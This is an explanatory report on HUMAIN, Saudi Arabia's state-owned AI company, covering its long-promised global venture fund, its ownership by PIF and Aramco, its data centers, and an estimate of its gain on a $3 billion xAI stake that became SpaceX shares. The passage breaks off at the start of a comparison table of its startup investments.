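# HUMAIN's plan for a global AI venture fund, and the protection of its data centers during the Iran war

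## What HUMAIN is and how a venture fund works

HUMAIN is Saudi Arabia's state-owned artificial intelligence company. It builds data centers, rents out their computing power, develops an Arabic language model called ALLaM and sells software that runs on top. It also buys shares in AI startups. In September 2026, its chief executive, Tareq Amin, told the news outlet Semafor that HUMAIN would launch a global venture capital fund by the end of the year and was "hardening" its data centers because of the war between the United States and Iran (Martin, 2026, *Saudi AI firm HUMAIN to launch giant global VC fund this year*). Amin wants the startups that take HUMAIN's money to run part of their computing in Saudi Arabia or bring staff there, so the fund would partly serve to fill the data centers that the war puts at risk.

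### What the company sells

On its website, HUMAIN divides its business into infrastructure, cloud, data and models, and applications. Infrastructure covers the data centers and the chips in them, while the cloud business rents out their processing power and storage over a network. Fortune (2025) judged that HUMAIN's biggest impact may come from building data centers and leasing them to AI companies and to hyperscalers, firms such as Amazon, Microsoft and Google that run very large cloud services.

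ALLaM is a large language model, the kind of program behind chatbots. HUMAIN developed it with SDAIA, the Saudi government's data and AI authority. According to Fortune, its makers wanted it to beat competitors at Arabic tasks and to avoid culturally and politically sensitive topics. HUMAIN Chat, an app that runs on ALLaM, came out on 25 August 2025, according to Al Majalla's *HUMAIN*. The company's other products include Horizon, a line of computers, and HUMAIN One, which it markets as an operating system for office work.

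In September 2026 HUMAIN presented a second Arabic model, humain-m3, which it had commissioned from the Chinese developer MiniMax (TradeArabia, *HUMAIN unveils frontier Arabic language model developed by MiniMax*, 2026). Two months later, Alhamawi (2026), in *HUMAIN CEO unveils December AI stack rollout, HUMAIN+ launch plans for 2027*, reported the company's promise to own its entire stack, from data center to application, and to have all of it "engineered, operated and built in the Kingdom". That promise is hard to reconcile with a model from MiniMax and chips from American designers such as Nvidia and Qualcomm, unless "engineered" mostly means assembled. Alhamawi also reported that an open-weight model with 3 trillion parameters, the numbers a model learns in training, would be available in Saudi Arabia in December. The developer of an open-weight model publishes its parameters so that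 others can run it on their own machines.

### Compute, megawatts, training and inference

HUMAIN's main product is compute, the processing power of AI chips. Most of these chips are graphics processing units (GPUs), which do huge numbers of simple calculations at the same time. A company that wants compute can buy and house its own chips or rent time on someone else's.

The industry usually measures a data center by the electrical power it can supply to its equipment, in megawatts, because power is often harder to get than floor space. A gigawatt is 1,000 megawatts. Semafor's *Saudi Arabia’s HUMAIN sharpens AI playbook* (2025) reports that HUMAIN and Nvidia planned 500 megawatts for "hundreds of thousands" of GPUs. If there were 300,000, each GPU would have about 1.7 kilowatts for itself and its share of the surrounding equipment, roughly what an electric kettle draws. Megawatts are an imperfect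 measure because a new chip does far more work per watt than an old one. You also can't tell from a figure in megawatts whether a building is running, under construction or only planned.

For HUMAIN that last difference is large. Data centers in Saudi Arabia had a total capacity of 467 megawatts in the first quarter of 2026, up from 68 in 2021, according to official Saudi figures cited in *Saudi’s Humain turns to outside investment* (Hancock, 2026). HUMAIN alone plans 3 gigawatts by 2030, more than six times that total, according to *Saudi Aramco acquires 49% of HUMAIN with $2.6 billion cash injection* (Abdel Azim, 2026). Two months earlier, Hancock had given the 2030 target as 1.9 gigawatts. Zawya's *Saudi Arabia's Humain, Canada's Cohere to work together on AI compute* reports that HUMAIN agreed to set aside at least 50 megawatts for Cohere, a Canadian developer of language models. That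 is more than a tenth of the country's capacity in early 2026.

Customers use compute for training and inference. Training creates or changes a model. Thousands of chips work together for weeks or months, adjusting the model's parameters until it gives better answers. Inference runs the finished model to answer a request, such as a question typed into a chatbot. HUMAIN advertises GPUs for training and LPUs, a type of chip from the American company Groq, for inference.

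An outage also affects training and inference differently. Engineers save copies of a model as they train it, so after a power cut they can resume from the last copy if it survived. When inference stops, users notice at once unless another site can take over. The distinction also matters for HUMAIN's dealings with Washington, because Amin says the company is allowed to run Chinese models for customers but not to let Chinese laboratories train their leading models on its chips.

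### Founding, leadership and owners

The Public Investment Fund (PIF), Saudi Arabia's sovereign wealth fund, launched HUMAIN on 12 May 2025. Semafor reported that the company was meant to consolidate and speed up the country's AI investments and make the kingdom a hub for computing power. PIF announced in *HRH Crown Prince launches HUMAIN as global AI powerhouse* (2025) that HUMAIN would "operate and invest" across the AI industry, so buying stakes in other firms was part of its role from the start. PIF also gave it the task of streamlining several data center projects and buying their hardware.

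President Donald Trump visited Riyadh that same week. On the morning of the launch, PIF's public relations firm, FTI Consulting, emailed the announcement to a contact with the words "As you prepare for President Trump's visit to Saudi Arabia this week". The email is public because American law requires firms that represent foreign governments to file such material with the Justice Department. HUMAIN then announced its partnership with Nvidia while Trump was in the city. The Saudi leadership probably timed the launch to coincide with the visit, though none of this proves it.

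Crown Prince Mohammed bin Salman, the country's de facto ruler, chairs both HUMAIN and PIF. Amin, a Jordanian-American technologist, has been chief executive since May 2025. According to the Milken Institute, an American think tank, he held senior jobs at Reliance Jio in India, Huawei and T-Mobile, then ran Rakuten's mobile network in Japan and later Aramco Digital, a subsidiary of the state oil company Aramco. This experience is good preparation for building large networks of machines quickly. The institute lists no investment firm among his earlier employers, so the people he hires to run a venture fund will matter a good deal.

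PIF at first owned all of HUMAIN. In October 2025 PIF (2025) announced that Aramco would take "a significant minority stake" and that the two would combine their AI programs in the company. The deal closed on 1 November 2026. Since then PIF has held 51% and Aramco 49%, as reported in Arab News' *Aramco closes $2.6bn deal for 49% stake in Humain* (2026). Aramco is paying partly in cash and partly in AI, computing and digital assets. (Martin already called Aramco a shareholder in September, two months before it became one.)

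HUMAIN remained under state control after the sale. The government owns most of Aramco, and PIF's governor, Yasir Al-Rumayyan, also chairs Aramco. Apart from Aramco's small minority of private shareholders, nobody outside the Saudi state has yet had to decide what HUMAIN is worth. Outside investors in a venture fund would at least have to decide whether to trust its management.

### How a venture capital fund works

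A venture capital fund pools investors' money to buy shares in young private companies, and earns its return when it sells those shares or when the companies list on a stock exchange. The investors, called limited partners, are typically pension funds, university endowments, insurers, rich families and sovereign wealth funds such as PIF. They promise a fixed sum but don't choose the companies. The manager, or general partner, finds the startups, negotiates the price and decides when to sell.

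A limited partner who promises $100 million pays it in installments, which the manager calls for as it finds companies to invest in, usually with a week or two's notice. The manager makes most first investments in the fund's first three to five years, and normally reserves some money to buy more of the companies that are doing well. Funds tend to last ten years or longer because startups can take that long to be sold or go public. Managers commonly charge about 2% of the promised money a year and keep about 20% of the profit.

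A venture fund's profit usually comes from very few companies. Suppose a fund pays $20 million for 10% of a startup. The startup later issues new shares to other investors, which shrinks the fund's stake to 7%. If a larger company then buys the startup for $3 billion, the fund receives $210 million. That covers the original purchase and nine others of the same size that became worthless. Managers therefore accept many failures, and for the same reason one big success is weak evidence about an investor's next picks.

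Before a sale, any gain exists only on paper. The manager values the shares at the price the startup's latest investors paid, and their value can fall before anyone receives cash.

### Whose money, and for what purpose

A company can also buy into startups without a fund, from its balance sheet, meaning with its own cash and borrowing. HUMAIN acquired its stakes in Elon Musk's AI company xAI and in Luma AI, a startup that makes video-generation software, before its planned fund existed. The company's executives and board decide on such purchases, there is no ten-year limit, and the company and its owners bear any loss. Such purchases also leave HUMAIN with less money to spend on data centers.

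Outside investors relieve that pressure by carrying part of the cost and risk. In return, they expect regular accounts, limits on what the manager may buy, and a manager who puts the investors' profit ahead of the parent company's other interests. Some corporate funds are separate partnerships with their own managers, but the parent is the only investor. The parent therefore still bears every loss, although outsiders can easily mistake such a fund for an ordinary one.

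A financial investor mainly wants its shares to gain value, while a strategic investor also wants the startup to do something for another part of its business, such as using its products or moving to its country. Amin indicated that HUMAIN is a strategic investor when he told Martin, "We don't do passive investments." Mohammed Soliman, who directs work on AI and compute infrastructure at the consultancy McLarty Associates, described the plan to Hancock as "industrial policy in a venture wrapper", intended to draw demand to Saudi compute.

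HUMAIN's interests may conflict with those of the fund's investors. In a hypothetical case, a fund that HUMAIN manages pays $50 million for shares in a startup, which agrees to spend $30 million of that on renting HUMAIN's chips. If the startup later fails, HUMAIN has still collected the rent, while a pension fund that invested in the same fund owns no data centers and has only the worthless shares. So the more a manager picks startups for the compute they will rent, the less attractive the fund becomes to anyone who just wants a return. HUMAIN could reply that cheap compute makes the startups more valuable, and Amin says its compute costs customers about 30% less than compute elsewhere. If that is right, requiring startups to rent from HUMAIN costs them little and may even help them. If it is wrong, startups with other offers will tend to take those, leaving the fund with startups that had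 no alternative.

### Announced, raised and invested money

News reports often attach a single large number to a fund, and the number can refer to very different things.

| Stage | What has happened | What is still open |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Announced | The manager has named a target size | Whether anybody will put money in |
| Raised | Investors have signed binding promises | When the manager will call the money |
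| Called | Investors have transferred some of it | Which companies it will go to |
| Invested | The fund has paid for shares | What the shares will fetch |
| Returned | The fund has sold shares and paid its investors | How the remaining shares will do |

Investors are obliged to pay only from the second row of the table onward. Managers usually raise money in rounds, called closings. They start investing after the first closing while seeking more investors, often for a year or longer, and the final total can be well above or below the target. A rich parent company can shorten the process by promising the whole sum itself. If the parent is state-owned, the question is then whether the state will keep paying when the manager asks for the promised money.

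HUMAIN's own fund illustrates the gap between the first row and the rest. Arab News' *PIF’s HUMAIN to launch $10bn AI fund in global tech push* (2025) reported in May 2025 that a $10 billion fund would start that summer. About fifteen months later, Amin still described the launch as yet to come. Martin's article lists the countries where the fund is to have offices, but it names no investors and gives no committed amount.

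## The fund plan, from May 2025 to December 2026

HUMAIN's plan for a venture fund became public on 28 May 2025, sixteen days after the company launched. In an interview published in the Financial Times (2025) as *Saudi Arabia seeks to use financial might to muscle into global AI industry*, Amin said that a fund named HUMAIN Ventures would launch that summer with an initial $10 billion to spend on startups in the United States, Europe and parts of Asia.

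Some of the coverage omitted the word "initial". The Saudi newspaper Okaz kept it, but Kumar (2025), in *Humain to bankroll AI startups with $10bn fund*, gave $10 billion as the amount the fund would have available to invest. If $10 billion was only the initial amount, Amin's later talk of a larger fund is less of a change than it seems.

### The talks with American firms

Amin also told the Financial Times that HUMAIN was in talks with OpenAI, xAI and Andreessen Horowitz, a large Californian venture capital firm. The newspaper linked these talks to HUMAIN's plans in general, not specifically to the fund. Besides investing in American startups through the fund, Amin wanted an American technology group to buy a stake in HUMAIN's data center business.

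Other outlets disagreed about what the talks covered. Semafor's *Saudi’s AI company HUMAIN plans $10B venture fund* (2025) says they were about joint projects. PYMNTS's *Saudi Arabia Unveils $10 Billion VC Fund* links them to the search for a data center partner, and Arab News wrote of "potential equity partnerships". According to Middle East AI News' *Saudi HUMAIN to create $10 billion venture fund*, HUMAIN was continuing a conversation with Andreessen Horowitz that PIF had begun by early 2024. None of these outlets reported that any of the three firms had agreed to invest in the fund or manage it.

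The fund was also a fairly small part of what Amin was proposing. He put the cost of HUMAIN's data centers at $77 billion, about eight times the fund's initial amount. When the newspaper asked whether low oil prices would affect spending, he replied, "can you afford as a country to miss the opportunity?"

### The missed date

The fund did not launch in the summer of 2025. HUMAIN had other news for international investors at a conference in Riyadh in late October. Al-Monitor (2025) listed Aramco's plan to buy a stake in HUMAIN, an agreement with the chip designer Qualcomm, and a $3 billion data center deal with AirTrunk, a company owned by the American investment firm Blackstone.

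HUMAIN did not officially disclose its first startup investment, in Luma AI, until 19 November 2025, according to Bloomberg Law's *Saudi’s Humain Backs AI Video Startup Luma at $4 Billion Value* (2025). This is weak evidence about when the fund launched, since a fund can buy shares without announcing it. Amin gave stronger evidence in September 2026, when he still spoke of the launch in the future tense.

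Neither Martin nor Hancock reported a reason for the delay. HUMAIN may have had more pressing uses for its money at home. In 2025 The Information's *Saudi Arabia, Looking Homeward in AI Buildout* reported that HUMAIN was shifting investment toward Saudi Arabia and had persuaded the American firms Cisco and AMD to put cash into a cloud project there. Amin said he wanted outsiders to supply a considerable part of the capital for the buildout, so that HUMAIN could spend most of its own on "strategic investments" such as acquisitions and AI applications. A global startup fund could count as a strategic investment, but it would have to compete with the others for HUMAIN's money.

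HUMAIN did not need the fund to invest, however. Within nine months of the interview, it had made deals involving two of the three firms Amin had named. It invested alongside Andreessen Horowitz in Luma's financing round, and in February 2026 it bought $3 billion of shares in xAI. The missed date is therefore weak evidence about HUMAIN's ability to find deals. A fund would most likely add outside investors' money and a staff dedicated to finding startups.

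### What Amin said in September 2026

Martin reported on 3 September 2026 that HUMAIN would launch a large venture capital fund that year, "potentially even bigger" than the planned $10 billion. Six days later, Hancock was more cautious about both the timing and the size, writing that the fund "could launch" at a larger scale by the end of 2026.

The fund is to have offices in the United States, Saudi Arabia, France and the United Kingdom. *The 'Switzerland' of AI* (Martin, 2026), the interview published a few days later, described HUMAIN itself as expanding with offices in the three countries outside Saudi Arabia. Both descriptions can be true if the fund's staff share HUMAIN's offices. It remains unclear whether the fund will have a separate organization, which would matter to anyone worried about its independence. The 2025 plan also included "parts of Asia", where the only listed office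 is the Saudi one, though the fund could still buy shares in countries where it has no staff.

Amin said HUMAIN wants a fund this large to "accelerate the pace of investment". Martin added that the company's early success with xAI had encouraged it to raise its ambitions, and Amin called that investment "a home run". But a $10 billion fund invested over the usual three to five years would spend between $2 billion and $3.3 billion a year, and HUMAIN spent $3 billion on xAI alone. In dollars, the fund might not be any faster than what the company already does, unless HUMAIN also kept making large purchases outside it. Amin's reason makes more sense if he means a larger number of deals, or a fund well above $10 billion.

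The condition that startups use Saudi data centers or bring staff to the country seems to be newer than the plan, because the Financial Times reported no such condition for the fund in 2025. Martin and Hancock both described the rule as applying to HUMAIN's investments in general, so a startup presumably could not avoid it by seeking money directly from HUMAIN instead of from the fund.

### HUMAIN Limitless

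The September announcement included a second vehicle, HUMAIN Limitless, to invest in and support AI companies in Saudi Arabia. In Martin's report, Amin did not give its size or opening date, or explain what the support would include. It could mean cheap compute, office space, introductions to government customers or more money.

The planned fund seems meant for companies abroad and Limitless for companies in Saudi Arabia, but some startups might qualify for both. Suppose a French startup takes money from the global fund and meets the condition by opening an engineering office in Riyadh. Limitless might then be able to support that office too, and the startup would be receiving Saudi state money through two channels. HUMAIN would need a rule about which vehicle pays for what, particularly if only one of them had outside investors.

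Phaze Ventures, an investment firm in Oman, has made a similar split. In October 2026 it launched one fund to invest internationally and another for Omani businesses that use AI, according to Wamda's *Oman's Phaze Ventures launches two AI funds targeting over $75 million* (2026). The funds have different main investors, so a backer that cares mostly about the home economy can support the domestic fund without also financing investments in North America.

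### Investments through "HUMAIN Ventures" before the launch

In August 2026, a month before Amin said the fund would launch, HUMAIN bought a stake in MOZN, a Saudi company whose software helps banks detect financial crime. Wamda's *Saudi AI firm MOZN secures strategic investment from HUMAIN* (2026) reports that this was HUMAIN's first investment in a Saudi company and one of its earliest under the name HUMAIN Ventures. The fund had that name in 2025, which suggests that it was already running.

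More likely, the name now refers to the part of HUMAIN that makes startup investments, which has probably been spending HUMAIN's own money so far. A company can set up such a team in a few weeks, without outside investors. This would explain why HUMAIN Ventures was buying shares in August while Amin still spoke of a future fund in September. It would also explain why a Saudi company received money under the name of a fund meant to invest abroad.

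Another possibility is warehousing, in which a manager buys stakes before a fund exists and moves them into it once investors have signed. If HUMAIN plans to do this with MOZN or with later purchases, such as the stake in the translation software company Arabic.AI that it announced on 1 September, the transfer price would matter. If HUMAIN paid $20 million for shares that were worth $30 million a year later, transferring them at $20 million would give the gain to the fund's investors, while charging $30 million would let HUMAIN keep it. If the shares had fallen in value, HUMAIN would do better to charge what it originally paid. Outside investors would want someone other than HUMAIN to set the price.

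Amin cites the success of HUMAIN's xAI investment when he talks about the fund, but the stake predates the fund, and nothing he has said suggests that new investors would share in the profit.

An American venture firm is also called Humain Ventures, and it appears to be unrelated to the Saudi company. Private Equity International's *Humain Ventures* lists an office in New York, while Altss' *Humain Ventures* places the firm in San Francisco and lists it as an adviser registered with the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC). An American filing under that name is therefore not evidence that the Saudi fund has started.

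### What HUMAIN has not disclosed

In his September statements, Amin left out most of what an outsider would need to judge the fund. He gave no final size and named no investors or managers. He did not say how much PIF and Aramco would contribute, whether the fund would invest in young or mature companies, or what legal form it would take.

Companies launching much smaller funds in the region have disclosed more. When Phaze launched its two funds, it gave a combined target of more than $75 million, said investors had already promised over $40 million, and named the main investors, including a subsidiary of Oman's sovereign wealth fund. The Dubai telecoms company du said its fund was worth $50 million and that an outside firm, Shorooq, would manage it, according to Zawya's *Dubai’s du launches $50mln venture capital fund, appoints Shorooq as manager*. The comparison is a little unfair, since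 those funds had launched and HUMAIN's was still a plan, but these are the details to look for when HUMAIN launches its fund.

**Size and stage.** What kind of investor the fund can be depends on its final size. With $10 billion, it could make three investments as large as the one in xAI, or 200 of $50 million each. Making 200 investments would require a big staff and a steady supply of good startups willing to accept the condition.

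The stage of the companies also matters, because few very young companies need much compute. A mature company costs more and has less room to grow, but it can rent enough chips to make a difference to a data center. HUMAIN's record so far points toward established companies. Luma was worth $4 billion when HUMAIN invested, MOZN dates from 2017 and has more than 150 customers, and Arabic.AI traces its beginnings to 2008, according to Wamda's *Arabic.AI secures strategic investment from HUMAIN* (2026).

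**Investors.** A list of investors would show whether anyone outside the Saudi state had examined the plan and agreed to share any losses. Amin told Martin that he wants 30% of HUMAIN's financing to come from its shareholders and 70% from third parties, and that the company is "not there yet". He was talking about HUMAIN as a whole, which mostly has to finance data centers. If the same split applied to a $10 billion fund, outsiders would provide $7 billion. A lender can accept a customer's long-term contract as security for a data center loan, but a venture fund has no such contract to offer, so its outside money would have to come from investors prepared to lose it.

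**PIF's and Aramco's shares.** If HUMAIN were the fund's only investor, its two owners, PIF and Aramco, would bear any losses roughly equally. Neither is an obvious source of $10 billion. Aramco is contributing about $2.6 billion in cash to HUMAIN in 2026, and Abdel Azim connects that deal with the plan for 3 gigawatts of data centers, which would cost more than $30 billion by Amin's figures. PIF has told its companies to "reduce their draw on the sovereign", as Kurt Davis Jr of the consultancy Alvarez & Marsal put it to Hancock. Unless the state made an exception for this fund and PIF committed a large sum directly, HUMAIN would have to persuade other investors.

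With the managers' names, an outsider could check their earlier investments. Their contracts would matter as much, because a bonus tied to the value of the fund's shares gives a manager a reason to turn down a weak startup even if it offers to rent a lot of chips. Du's choice of an outside manager is one way to put some distance between a company and its fund's investment decisions.

**Legal form.** A separate partnership would have its own accounts, while the results of a budget inside HUMAIN would be combined with the company's. The choice also affects public disclosure. Someone who manages other people's money from an office in the United States would probably have to file public reports with the SEC, which a company that invests only its own money generally doesn't have to do.

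HUMAIN's planned stock market listing might eventually require it to disclose some of this, because listed companies have to publish audited accounts. Amin aims to list the company in Saudi Arabia and New York by 2029, according to Hancock, but Arab News' *From launch to IPO* (2026) notes that the company has set no definite timetable.

### The position in early December 2026

As of 5 December 2026, HUMAIN appears not to have launched the fund. The English-language and Arabic press seem not to have reported a launch, a first closing or the name of an investor. A first closing could have taken place in private, but HUMAIN publicizes even modest partnerships, so it would probably have announced a $10 billion fund that its chief executive had promised twice.

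The company made other news in the autumn. Aramco completed its purchase on 1 November. About a week later, the Saudi news site Akhbaar24 reported that the kingdom's National Infrastructure Fund had agreed to provide HUMAIN with 2.5 billion riyals, roughly $670 million, for chips and power plants. On 11 November HUMAIN invited journalists to its Riyadh offices. According to Alhamawi's report, the main announcements there were the large open-weight model due in December and HUMAIN+, a learning platform planned for 2027.

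The 2.5 billion riyals are separate from the $2.5 billion that HUMAIN was also trying to raise from investors in September for a fund to finance data centers. That fund would own a share of buildings and equipment, and money in it would not count toward the venture fund.

Amin can still meet his deadline of the end of December. Whether he does depends largely on what HUMAIN counts as a launch. A ceremony announcing a target of $15 billion would satisfy the promise as he worded it, but the fund would still have only a target and no known investors, as in May 2025. When Phaze announced its two funds, it had promises for more than half of its target, and the funds had already made ten investments. To match that proportion, HUMAIN would have to show signed commitments of more than $5 billion.

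## The $3 billion investment in xAI

HUMAIN invested $3 billion in Elon Musk's xAI, the developer of the chatbot Grok, in early 2026. Amin called the investment "a home run." By mid-November HUMAIN had probably gained about $1 billion on it, or roughly a third, which is a good result for less than ten months. That figure is an estimate, however, and HUMAIN may not have sold any of the shares.

### How xAI shares became SpaceX shares

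HUMAIN bought its xAI shares in the company's Series E, a private fundraising round. The round raised $20 billion, according to MENA Startup Digest's *HUMAIN Plans Global VC Fund Exceeding $10B*, so HUMAIN supplied 15% of it.

HUMAIN owned xAI shares only briefly. SpaceX, Musk's rocket and satellite company, completed its purchase of xAI on 2 February, according to its draft listing prospectus, *Amendment No. 2 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026). Converge Digest reported that HUMAIN had invested just days earlier. When HUMAIN announced its investment in February, its xAI shares had already become SpaceX shares, and it described itself as "a significant minority shareholder".

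SpaceX listed on the Nasdaq in June, selling about 556 million new shares at $135 each and raising a record $75 billion (Tech Times, *SpaceX IPO Opens at $135 on Nasdaq*, 2026). The shares closed at $160.95 on 12 June, their first day of trading (Ehsan, *Saudi Arabia’s Wealth Fund Has 80% of Its U.S. Stock Portfolio*, 2026).

### Working out the gain

HUMAIN has not disclosed how many SpaceX shares it received, and SpaceX's table of large shareholders lists only those with at least 5%. However, the prospectus gives figures for Musk's car company, Tesla, which are a good substitute. In January, Tesla agreed to invest $2 billion in the same xAI round. The merger closed before regulators had cleared Tesla's purchase, so in March Tesla received SpaceX shares instead. After a five-for-one split in May, Tesla had 18,990,195 shares, which works out at $105.32 each.

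Investors in the same round normally pay the same price. If HUMAIN did, its $3 billion became about 28.5 million SpaceX shares.

| Date in 2026 | Price of a SpaceX share | Estimated value of HUMAIN's shares | Gain |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Purchase, on Tesla's terms | $105.32 | $3.00 billion | – |
| 11 June, offer price | $135.00 | $3.85 billion | 28% |
| 12 June, first close | $160.95 | $4.58 billion | 53% |
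| 30 June | $170.86 | $4.87 billion | 62% |
| 30 September | $150.86 | $4.30 billion | 43% |
| 17 November | $141.70 | $4.04 billion | 35% |

The main uncertainty is the price HUMAIN paid. If its terms were 10% better or worse than Tesla's, the shares it held were worth between $3.6 billion and $4.4 billion on 17 November. SpaceX also paid xAI's shareholders $2.9 billion in cash as part of the merger, but HUMAIN mentioned only shares.

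Tesla's price also gives a rough valuation for xAI. SpaceX issued about 2.2 billion post-split shares for the company. At $105.32 each, those shares and the cash came to about $236 billion. Despite investing $3 billion, HUMAIN would therefore have owned only about 1.3% of xAI, and would now own about 0.2% of SpaceX.

SpaceX's total valuation is a less reliable guide to HUMAIN's gain than its share price. Wealth Professional's *SpaceX begins launch sequence with historic IPO filing* reported a valuation of $1.25 trillion after the merger and an expected valuation of about $1.75 trillion at the listing, a rise of 40%. The share price rose only 28% over the same period because the company had more shares by then, including those it sold in the listing.

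The research firm Morningstar thought the market price was too high. In June, at the time of the listing, it valued SpaceX at $780 billion, or about $60 a share. At that price HUMAIN's stake would be worth $1.7 billion, a loss of more than 40%. SpaceX had lost $4.9 billion in 2025 and another $4.3 billion in the first quarter of 2026. It has since reported a profit of $4.4 billion for the third quarter, so Morningstar's estimate probably deserves less weight now, though it still shows that HUMAIN's investment was risky.

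### Could HUMAIN have sold?

Kingdom Holding, another Saudi investor in SpaceX, updated the value of its stake when SpaceX set the offer price, according to Zawya's *Saudi Kingdom Holding updates valuation of SpaceX stake*. But SpaceX's early shareholders could not immediately turn paper gains into cash.

They had agreed to a lock-up, a ban on selling for some time after the listing, which keeps holders from pushing down the price by selling many shares at once. It lasts 180 days for most of them, though not for Musk, and some shares are released early. They could sell 20% of their shares after SpaceX published its second-quarter results, 7% more on each of five dates between August and October, and another 28% after the third-quarter results. They could also sell another 10% in the summer if the share price stayed at least 30% above the offer price for long enough. The rest can be sold from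 around 8 December.

Several shareholders accepted a longer lock-up on some of their shares. They can't sell any of these shares until SpaceX publishes its results for the fourth quarter of 2026, and the final batch stays locked until after the results for the second quarter of 2027.

HUMAIN has not said which lock-up applies to it. Under the shorter one, it could have sold at least 83% of its shares by early December. Under the longer one, it may not have been able to sell any by then. Either way, it could have sold at most 37% by 3 September, the day Semafor published Amin's "home run" remark, so most of the gain he was describing was unrealized. The share price was lower in mid-November than at the end of either June or September, so it has probably fallen since his remark.

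### PIF's $26 billion stake

In August, PIF disclosed that it had held about 154 million SpaceX shares at the end of June, according to CairoScene's *Saudi PIF Discloses $26.38 Billion Stake in SpaceX* (2026). Martin mentioned this stake, worth about $26 billion, right after Amin's remark about the home run, so a reader could easily conclude that HUMAIN's $3 billion had become $26 billion.

HUMAIN did not get 154 million shares for its $3 billion. That would have meant paying about $19 a share, less than a fifth of what Tesla paid in the same round.

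The $26 billion comes from a Form 13F, a quarterly report in which large investors list their US-traded shares for the SEC. The form gives the number of shares and their value on the last day of the quarter but not the purchase price, so nobody can calculate a return from it.

According to Ehsan, the origin of PIF's shares is unconfirmed. PIF reportedly owned just under 1% of SpaceX before the listing and had discussed becoming an anchor investor, one that commits early to buying a large block of the shares on offer. One percent was about 125 million shares at the time, which leaves roughly 30 million of PIF's shares unexplained. HUMAIN's estimated 28.5 million shares would account for nearly all of these if PIF counts the shares of a company it controls. A purchase of about $4 billion at the offer price would also account for them. In either case, more than 80% of PIF's stake did not come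 from HUMAIN's $3 billion investment.

PIF reported the same number of shares for 30 September. If HUMAIN's shares are among them, HUMAIN had probably sold none by then. The value of PIF's reported shares had dropped to $23.25 billion, still about 80% of its US stock holdings, according to Arab News' *SpaceX makes up 80% of Saudi sovereign wealth fund’s US stock investments* (2026). By 17 November it was down to about $21.8 billion. PIF doesn't get all of HUMAIN's estimated $1 billion gain, because Aramco owns 49% of HUMAIN and has a claim to about $500 million of it.

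### xAI as a customer

HUMAIN had a second reason to be interested in xAI, because the two companies were already planning a data center project together. In November 2025, three months before the investment became public, they agreed on a 500-megawatt data center for xAI in Saudi Arabia, with chips from Nvidia (Kahn, 2025, *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang earnings call namechecked Saudi AI company Humain*). According to Converge Digest, the companies planned to jointly develop more than 500 megawatts, and the plan also included using xAI's Grok models in the kingdom.

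The site would have more capacity than all of Saudi Arabia's data centers combined had in early 2026, so it can't have been complete then. Neither company appears to have reported since that any part of it is running. According to SpaceX's prospectus, substantially all of its long-lived assets, such as buildings and servers, were in the United States at the end of 2025. This is only weak evidence about the site's progress, since the agreement was then about six weeks old and HUMAIN might own the site itself.

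Since the agreement, xAI has become part of SpaceX, which sells compute to other companies. In May 2026, SpaceX signed a contract to provide computing capacity to Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, until May 2029. Axios' *Elon Musk's SpaceX IPO filing is out* (2026) put the contract's value at $1.25 billion a month, though either side can cancel with 90 days' notice. By November, Anthropic's agreements with SpaceX were worth up to $120.5 billion, according to IBTimes UK's *'Misanthropic and Evil'* (2026).

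It is unclear how this affects the Saudi project. A company with that much capacity to sell may have no urgent need for a data center in a region at war. But the more capacity SpaceX promises to customers, the more it may have to find elsewhere for its own models, and HUMAIN says it can offer that cheaply. SpaceX can also afford to build its own data centers. It spent $18.4 billion on equipment and construction in the second quarter alone, six times what HUMAIN invested. Its longer-term plans include data centers in space, and part of Musk's pay depends on building them.

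HUMAIN's estimated stake in SpaceX carries less than 0.05% of the votes, while Musk was due to hold about 82% after the listing. Despite Amin's rule against passive investments, HUMAIN can therefore do little as a shareholder except hold or sell. Any influence over where xAI runs its models has to come from the data center agreement, whose terms are mostly unknown. If the project goes ahead, years of rent from a 500-megawatt customer could easily be worth more to HUMAIN than the gain on the shares.

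### What one success says about a fund

The xAI deal has several weaknesses as evidence for a larger fund. It is a single investment, and everyone who bought into the round on the same terms made the same percentage. Tesla's $2 billion grew by the same percentage as the estimate for HUMAIN's $3 billion. Insider Monkey's *NVIDIA Corporation (NVDA)’s Space Exploration Technologies (SPCX) Stake Traces Back* also links Nvidia's SpaceX stake, worth about $21 billion at the end of June, to the merger.

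HUMAIN also didn't have to discover xAI, which was already worth more than $200 billion and had one of the world's best-known founders. HUMAIN had to judge the price, and investing took some courage given xAI's losses, but a venture fund mostly has to judge companies that few people have heard of.

It is also doubtful how much of the gain came from xAI, which made up roughly a fifth of the combined company's value at the merger. Rockets and satellite internet brought in about 83% of the combined 2025 revenue of SpaceX, xAI and the social network X. So when SpaceX's shares rose, HUMAIN profited largely from businesses that have little to do with AI. HUMAIN may have known about the merger when it paid. If so, it was buying into SpaceX before the listing, which would have been a sensible bet but a different one from picking an AI startup.

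Venture investors usually reserve "home run" for an investment that returns at least ten times its cost, but HUMAIN's shares were worth about 1.3 times their cost in November. The $1 billion gain would cover the complete loss of about twenty investments of $50 million each, or a tenth of a $10 billion fund.

HUMAIN can reply that getting into the round was the achievement. The most sought-after startups choose their investors, and most people who wanted xAI shares in January could not get any. The share prices support this argument. By 17 November, HUMAIN had gained about 35%, while someone who bought SpaceX at the offer price in June had gained only 5% and someone who bought at the end of the first day had lost 12%. Most of HUMAIN's profit therefore came from buying before the public could. If it can keep getting into such rounds, it doesn't need to be unusually good at spotting unknown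 companies.

This is a serious argument, but only for a fund that backs large companies in need of data centers. A round of $20 billion needs investors who can write very large checks, and HUMAIN could do that without a fund. Its other attraction was probably the planned data center, though Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, said that his company's partnership with Musk had brought the xAI project to Saudi Arabia. None of this would help much in choosing among hundreds of small startups in Paris or London, most of which don't need a 500-megawatt data center.

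A fund that made a few very large investments in mature companies would make better use of HUMAIN's advantages. But it would have so few holdings that one bad year for AI shares could ruin it. Outside investors would also want to know whether HUMAIN or the fund would get the next deal of this kind. HUMAIN bought its xAI shares for itself. Unless the fund's contracts prevented it, HUMAIN could do the same again and leave the fund with only the deals HUMAIN didn't want.

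## Investments with conditions: Luma AI, MOZN and Arabic.AI

Companies smaller than SpaceX may need HUMAIN's money enough to accept conditions. They must either do computing in Saudi Arabia or bring staff there, but Amin gave no minimum for either, so in theory a startup could comply by renting a few chips or hiring a few people in Riyadh.

In practice, the condition has varied widely between companies. Luma AI publicly committed to moving much of its computing to Saudi Arabia and opened an office there. MOZN and Arabic.AI announced joint products with HUMAIN but no compute purchases or job numbers.

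| | Luma AI | MOZN | Arabic.AI |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
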